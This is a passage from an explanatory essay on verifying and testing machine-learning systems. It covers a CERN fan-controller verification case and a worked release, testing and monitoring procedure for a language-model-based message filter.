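One question was whether the network could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range. Verifiers prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers had the verifier try to prove the opposite, that no input leads to a speed in that range. A counterexample was the desired result, because it was an input for which the fan would run at one of those speeds.

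This property covers only a single decision. A requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" is much harder to prove, because each fan speed changes the temperature, which changes the network's next input. The verifier has to follow both the network and the system it controls over time. Some methods do this for a limited number of steps. General software verifiers can express the full requirement, but Fink and colleagues found them unsuitable for large networks. The message filter has a similar problem, since senders see which messages get blocked and change the next ones.

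Fink and colleagues conclude that no single method covers all of CERN's needs. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found few tests in real-world conditions, so CERN's experience is probably typical.

### Making the filter easier to check

The simplest way to keep evidence valid is to change the classifier less often. Proofs about a frozen filter stay valid, and each month of labelled samples adds to its test record. But the traffic keeps changing, so the company can't freeze the filter for ever. A good compromise is to freeze only the language model and retrain a small classifier on top, which takes little computation to train and verify.

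Averaging the scores of several training runs means that fewer messages change label by chance at each update. If the company trains nine copies with different seeds and averages their scores, the part of the score that varies independently between copies shrinks to a third. Mistakes that all nine copies share remain. Verification needn't become much harder, because if a verifier proves that every copy scores a set of inputs as harmful, the average does too.

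A simple fallback can catch some of the remaining errors. Suppose a short program checks each message against a list of known scam links, and a scam gets through only if both this program and the classifier miss it. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection* describes a simple bound for such pairs:

P(both fail) ≤ p × π,

where p is the classifier's failure rate and π is the probability that the simple program has any flaw at all. If the classifier misses 1% of these scams and π is 5%, at most 5 in 10,000 should get through on average.

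The bound assumes that a flawed fallback fails whenever the classifier does, so it doesn't require the two programs to fail independently. It does need a believable value for π, which is much easier to get for a short program that looks up links than for a neural network. Similarly, the software in Littlewood and Wright's reactor example had to meet only a modest target, mainly because the reactor had a simple backup system that used no software.

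### A release procedure for the filter

Suppose the company builds its filter this way, with a frozen language model, nine small classifiers and a list of scam links. It writes down in advance which changes count as routine, such as new training messages. If the company changes the language model or the definition of "harmful", it treats the filter as a new system and repeats the whole assessment.

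| Check | When | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| People relabel a sample of the training data, and a program removes copies of test messages | Every update | Few wrong labels, none concentrated in one language or type |
| 10,000 fresh random messages | Every update | False alarms and misses both below fixed limits |
| 3,000 calls for help | Every update | None blocked |
| Old and new filters on 1,000 threats of violence | Every update | No net loss beyond what a change of seed causes |
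| Harmful messages with their links removed | Every update | Almost all still labelled harmful |
| Proof of the scam-link rule, then a million automatic tests | Every update | Proof succeeds and no test fails |
| Proofs for rewordings of 500 known threats | Every update | Extra tests wherever a proof is lost |
| 59 complete filters from new seeds | When the recipe's settings change, and once a quarter | All pass the checks above |

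The company can't collect 3,000 new calls for help every month, so it reuses one set for a year and tells its engineers only whether the filter passed. After correcting for 12 rounds of reuse, a pass puts an upper bound of about 4 in 1,000 on the share of such calls that the filter blocks. If a filter fails, the engineers need to read the message it blocked, so the company retires the set and collects a new one about twice as large, in line with Littlewood and Wright's stricter rule.

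For the scam-link rule, the verifier proves that increasing the number of scam links never lowers the difference between any copy's harmful and harmless scores (harmful minus harmless). The same is then true of the average of the nine copies. The proof allows for rounding, and an independent program checks the proof log. The company also confirms that the weights on its servers are the ones it verified. If a proof for a reworded threat no longer holds, the release can still go ahead, because the counterexample may not match any real sentence.

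A claim about the recipe requires 59 filters, with nine small classifiers for each, so the quarterly check requires 531 classifiers. The other checks still run on every update, because the training data will have changed.

If the new filter passes, the company runs it alongside the old one for a week without letting it block anything. Reviewers label a random sample of the messages on which the two filters disagree, since these are the messages the update will affect. The company then gives the new filter to 1% of users, and later to everyone.

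While the filter is in use, reviewers label 200 random messages a day, plus extra samples of blocked messages and messages with borderline scores. The company tracks appeals and the share of messages blocked, and investigates sudden changes in either. If the filter blocks a call for help, or reviewers find more errors than the limits allow, the company switches back to the previous version. That version's proofs still hold, but its test results come from an earlier month's traffic, so reviewers label a fresh sample for it.
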